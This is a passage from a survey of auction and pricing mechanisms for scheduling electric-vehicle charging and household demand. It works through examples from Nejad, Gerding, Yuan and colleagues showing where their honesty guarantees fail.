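The simplest pricing rule is first come, first served. Suppose the first unit costs 20, 30 and 50 yen in three successive hours, and each further unit in the same hour costs 10% more. A driver who can take one unit an hour pays 20 yen for her first unit, 30 for her second and 50 for her third. If she buys two units, the next driver's prices are 22, 33 and 50 yen. Booking late never lowers these prices, and they also meet the conditions for honesty described earlier.

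These prices don't change if electricity turns out cheaper than expected. A second rule sets each hour's price as if all the other cars present were charging at full speed and electricity were as expensive as it could get, then lowers it if the actual cost is lower. With its standard settings, this rule never runs a deficit, but it turns away many drivers when supply is tight. The third rule, covered earlier, charges for the value that others lose. When supply is very tight, it can even deliver energy that costs more in total than it is worth to the drivers. The tightest supply tested was extreme, with each unit in an hour costing 50% more than the last, so the tenth cost 38 times as much as the first.

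Bostandoost, Sun and colleagues (2023) also study limited charging capacity with energy costs that change over time, but in their design each driver only has to accept or decline a price the operator quotes her on arrival.

### Interrupting a charge

An operator could also do without both promises and forecasts, and simply interrupt cars when better ones arrive. In 2017, Nejad, Mashayekhy and colleagues, in *Online Scheduling and Pricing for Electric Vehicle Charging*, compared three ways of choosing which car to charge next. Each driver needs a fixed number of units and pays nothing if she doesn't get all of them. One of their examples has a single charger that delivers one unit an hour:

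| Car | Arrives | Leaves | Units needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 8 |

If the operator always charges the car with the highest value, it leaves cars 1 and 3 partly charged and completes only car 4, for a total of 10. If it charges the car with the highest value per unit, it completes cars 3 and 5, for a total of 15. The third rule multiplies the value per unit by one plus the number of units already received, so cars gain priority as they charge. The operator then completes cars 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 20.

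Nejad and colleagues state that honesty is a dominant strategy under all three rules, because each winner pays her critical value. But the payment they specify is based only on the rivals a car displaces from the hour when it finishes charging, so it is too low for some cars that need several hours.

Suppose a driver is parked for exactly three hours, needs to charge in all three, and values the full charge at 6. One rival is there only for hour 1 and would pay 10 for a single unit, and another is there only for hour 3 and would pay 1. If the operator allocates by reported value per unit, an honest driver offers 2 a unit, loses hour 1 and can't finish. If she reports 31 instead, she wins all three hours. The price then depends only on the rival in hour 3, so she pays 3 and gains 3, while the total value of the allocation falls from 11 to 6. Her true critical value is 30, and making her pay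 that would remove the gain.

The proof also covers false reports of value and amount, but not of times. This gap is harmless for the two fixed-priority rules, because a longer stay only adds hours in which the car might win energy.

Hybrids, which Nejad and colleagues see as particularly suitable customers, pose another difficulty. A car that doesn't receive its full request pays nothing and keeps whatever energy it did receive. The model treats this energy as worthless to the driver, but a hybrid can use it. A hybrid driver might therefore ask for more than she expects to get.

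In simulations with made-up requests, the second and third rules came very close to the best total possible with hindsight. They ran in milliseconds, while the exact optimum could not be computed within an hour once a site with 50 units an hour had more than 100 arrivals an hour. The simulations assumed that drivers were honest and did not test whether the payments would keep them honest.

### When charging stations have private costs

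In all of these mechanisms, a single operator controls the supply. *Two-Sided Online Markets for Electric Vehicle Charging* (Gerding, Stein and colleagues, 2013) studies a reservation market with many independent charging stations. Drivers arrive over time, and each wants one slot but may value every station and time differently. The stations report what it costs them to give up a slot. For example, suppose a station with two chargers sells slots for $10 to drivers without reservations, and always fills one charger but fills the second only half the time. Reserving one slot then costs the station $5 on average in lost sales, and reserving the second costs another $10.

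The operator gives each arriving driver the slot with the greatest difference between her value and the station's reported cost, and charges her that cost. Reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for drivers. They also don't gain by waiting, because a station's later reservations never cost less than its earlier ones.

Stations are harder to keep honest because a station can sell more by overstating its costs. Suppose a station has one charger and two slots that cost it 2 each. The first driver values slot 1 at 6 and slot 2 at 5, and the second values them at 10 and 0. If the station reports its true costs, the first driver takes slot 1 and the second gets nothing. If it reports costs of 8 and 3, the first driver takes slot 2 and the second takes slot 1, so the station sells both slots.

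No payment can fix this, because the extra payment for selling both slots would have to be at most 2 and at least 3. A station with costs of 2 and 2 sells only slot 1 when it reports truthfully, so if the extra payment exceeded 2, it would exaggerate its costs to sell both. A station with costs of 8 and 3 sells both when it reports truthfully, so if the extra payment were below 3, it would understate its costs to sell only slot 1. The same problem would arise with cars that sell energy back to the grid, if they could offer it in several hours and the operator matched them with buyers in this way.

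Gerding and colleagues therefore compared three imperfect payments:

- **Posted price.** The station receives the cost it reported. The operator's books balance, but the station has an obvious reason to exaggerate.
- **Reverse Vickrey.** The station receives the highest price at which it would still have beaten the driver's next-best option. It would be honest if this driver were the last one.
- **Critical value.** The station receives the highest total cost it could have reported while selling the same slots. It is honest if it has one charger and every driver can use only one particular time.

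The last two can leave the operator with a deficit. In the simulations, stations adjusted their reports one after another until none could do better or 100 rounds had passed. With posted prices or reverse Vickrey payments, the market reached about 90–95% of the optimum. It did much worse when stations reported honestly, because the operator then gave slots to whoever came first. Exaggerated costs kept some slots free for later drivers who valued them more.

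The critical-value payment performed poorly even where it led stations to report truthfully, and it produced a large deficit when there were many drivers. With reverse Vickrey payments, the operator lost about 10% of the optimal total value when stations adjusted their reports in the parking scenario. Posted prices caused no such loss but were less stable. When there were about as many drivers as stations, the stations often undercut each other until some dropped out, then raised their prices and started again.

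The stations in these simulations adjusted their prices against the same set of drivers each time, so in effect they learned which drivers would come. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers change from day to day. Real stations would have to estimate demand, and might keep slots free for drivers who never arrive.

Drivers' plans may change after they reserve a charging session. *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* lets drivers swap their reserved sessions in a second market on the day of charging. The paper compares several mechanisms by whether they are truthful and efficient, balance the budget and take earlier reservations into account.

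### Voltage limits

The charging-site models above describe the grid with a single number for each hour, either the power available or its cost. But power lines also have voltage limits. Drawing power lowers the voltage along the line, and a car at the far end usually lowers it more than one next to the transformer. The operator therefore can't treat a kilowatt drawn by one car as interchangeable with a kilowatt drawn by another.

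Suppose a line can tolerate a voltage drop of 3 units. Charging the car at the far end would cause a drop of 3, and charging each of three cars near the transformer would add 1. The far driver values a charge at 8, and the near drivers value one at 5, 4 and 2. Charging the three near cars gives the highest total value, 11, but an operator that starts with the highest individual value charges the far car and then cannot charge the others without exceeding the limit.

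Under VCG payments, a driver could gain by lying here. If the driver with a value of 5 reports 9, the operator charges the three near cars. The others then get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had without her, so she pays 2 and gains 3. Critical-value payments would remove her incentive to lie, because she would have to pay 8 for a charge she values at 5, but the total value would stay at 8.

With only four cars, the operator could compare every combination. On a real alternating-current network, the equations are nonlinear, so the effects of different cars don't simply add up. The voltage also depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. A solver may find an allocation that is better than any similar one but not the best overall, and VCG payments then give some users a reason to lie. The operator can simplify the equations, but the resulting schedule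 may break a voltage limit. If the operator then has to disconnect a car, the payments it calculated no longer match what drivers received.

Pre-commitment would also need care, because the proof that it is truthful assumes that if a car fits into the schedule, the same car with a longer stay also fits. In Stein and colleagues' model, checking whether a car fits is a standard network flow problem with fixed capacities, so it can be solved exactly. With the full voltage equations, an imperfect solver might find a schedule for the short stay but miss one for the long stay. The dynamic VCG mechanism for balancing a power grid, described earlier, leaves out network limits.

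### Shifting household demand a day ahead

In Enki, a mechanism for reducing a neighborhood's peak demand, all households report the day before and the operator plans the whole day at once, so Enki is not an online mechanism. In *A Mechanism for Cooperative Demand-Side Management*, Yuan, Hang and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee of honesty so that the operator could cover its costs and calculate payments quickly.

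Each household reports how many hours of power it needs and the period in which it could use them. The mechanism assumes that households report the number of hours truthfully. The neighborhood's cost in each hour rises with the square of its consumption, so spreading demand out saves money. The operator schedules the least flexible households first and schedules each one's use when it adds least to the peak.

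Enki then divides the cost, with a possible markup, according to each household's flexibility. Flexibility is the length of the household's reported period divided by the hours it needs, then by the average number of households that want each hour in that period. Suppose three households need one hour of power each. The first can use it only from 6 to 7 pm, and the other two at any time from 6 to 8 pm. The first has a flexibility of 1/3 and the others 0.8. Under Enki's formula, the first pays about 40% of the cost and the others about 30% each.

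A household could exaggerate its flexibility and then use power when it likes, so Enki charges households more if they "defect" by using power outside their assigned hours. Yuan and colleagues argue that, with many households, honest reporting is then best on average for each household if the others are honest. But their proof considers only a household that exaggerates and then has to defect. It omits the case where the assigned hours happen to suit that household, so it gets the discount without being flexible. In a simulation with 50 households, honest reporting was best for the one household they tested.

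The operator always recovers its costs, but some households may pay more than the power is worth to them. In simulations with 10 to 50 households, the quick schedule cost about as much as the optimal one. With more than 40 households, the optimal schedule took around 600 times as long to compute.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Enki on people. Twenty computer science students played 16 rounds of an online game alongside artificial households, and earned $10 plus a cent for every point. The game showed the students their true needs and gave them a calculator for comparing reports. The students defected in 36% of the first four rounds but only 12.5% of the last eight. The share of reports that exactly matched their true needs rose from 23.75% to 37.5%.

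The students may have learned from experience, but the artificial households also changed, with half defecting in the first eight rounds and none in the last eight. The study had no comparison group with a different payment rule, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to Enki. Even at the end, most reports weren't exactly honest, and four students said they hadn't understood the game at all. A Bayes-Nash guarantee assumes that users expect the others to be honest, but these students would have had little reason to expect that.

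### From simulations to practice

The designs differ in what users can hide, what the operator has to predict and how strong the case for honesty is:

| Design | Private information | Forecast | Honesty | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment, Stein and colleagues | Drivers' needs, values, speeds and times | Arrivals | Dominant strategy | Simulation with real journeys |
| Uncertain costs, Hayakawa and colleagues (2018) | Drivers' values, speeds and times | Electricity costs | Dominant strategy | Simulation with a travel survey |
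| Interruptible charging, Nejad and colleagues | Drivers' needs, values and times | None | Dominant strategy claimed, but the payment can be too low | Simulation with made-up drivers |
| Two-sided market, Gerding and colleagues | Drivers' values, stations' costs | Stations estimate demand | Dominant strategy for drivers only | Simulation with made-up drivers and stations |
| Enki, Yuan and colleagues | Households' preferred hours | Households predict their own use | Bayes-Nash, on average | Simulation and a game with 20 students |

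Even the simulations with real journeys had to assume how much each driver valued a charge. They also assumed that drivers would understand the mechanism and respond as the theory predicts. Stein and colleagues planned real-world trials in 2012, focused on how drivers would state their preferences. Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2016) later took up user interface design for charging markets in *Bid2Charge*. Companies have remained interested, and Hayakawa (2026) presented *オークション理論に基づくEV充電スケジュールと課金メカニズムの設計* ("Designing EV charging schedules and pricing mechanisms based on auction theory") for Toyota's central research laboratory at a seminar in February.

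Most drivers today pay a tariff, a set of prices that the supplier announces in advance. The price may be the same all day or vary with the time of use. *Tariff Design*, a guide for decision-makers, describes time-varying tariffs as a way to encourage charging that suits the grid. It also mentions demand charges, which can help recover the fixed cost of charging equipment but may not suit households or new markets. Some tariffs follow the wholesale market more closely. In Illinois, for example, customers of the utility ComEd can choose prices that change every hour.

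A tariff avoids false reports because drivers don't report anything. They see the prices and charge when it suits them. But the prices don't respond to how many cars are plugged in on a particular street. If 40 drivers set their 3 kW chargers to start when a cheap rate begins at midnight, they draw 120 kW at once, even if most would have been just as happy to charge at three. Yuan and colleagues also object that time-varying prices often move the peak instead of removing it. To spread the charging over the night, an operator has to ask each driver when the car must leave and how much energy it needs.
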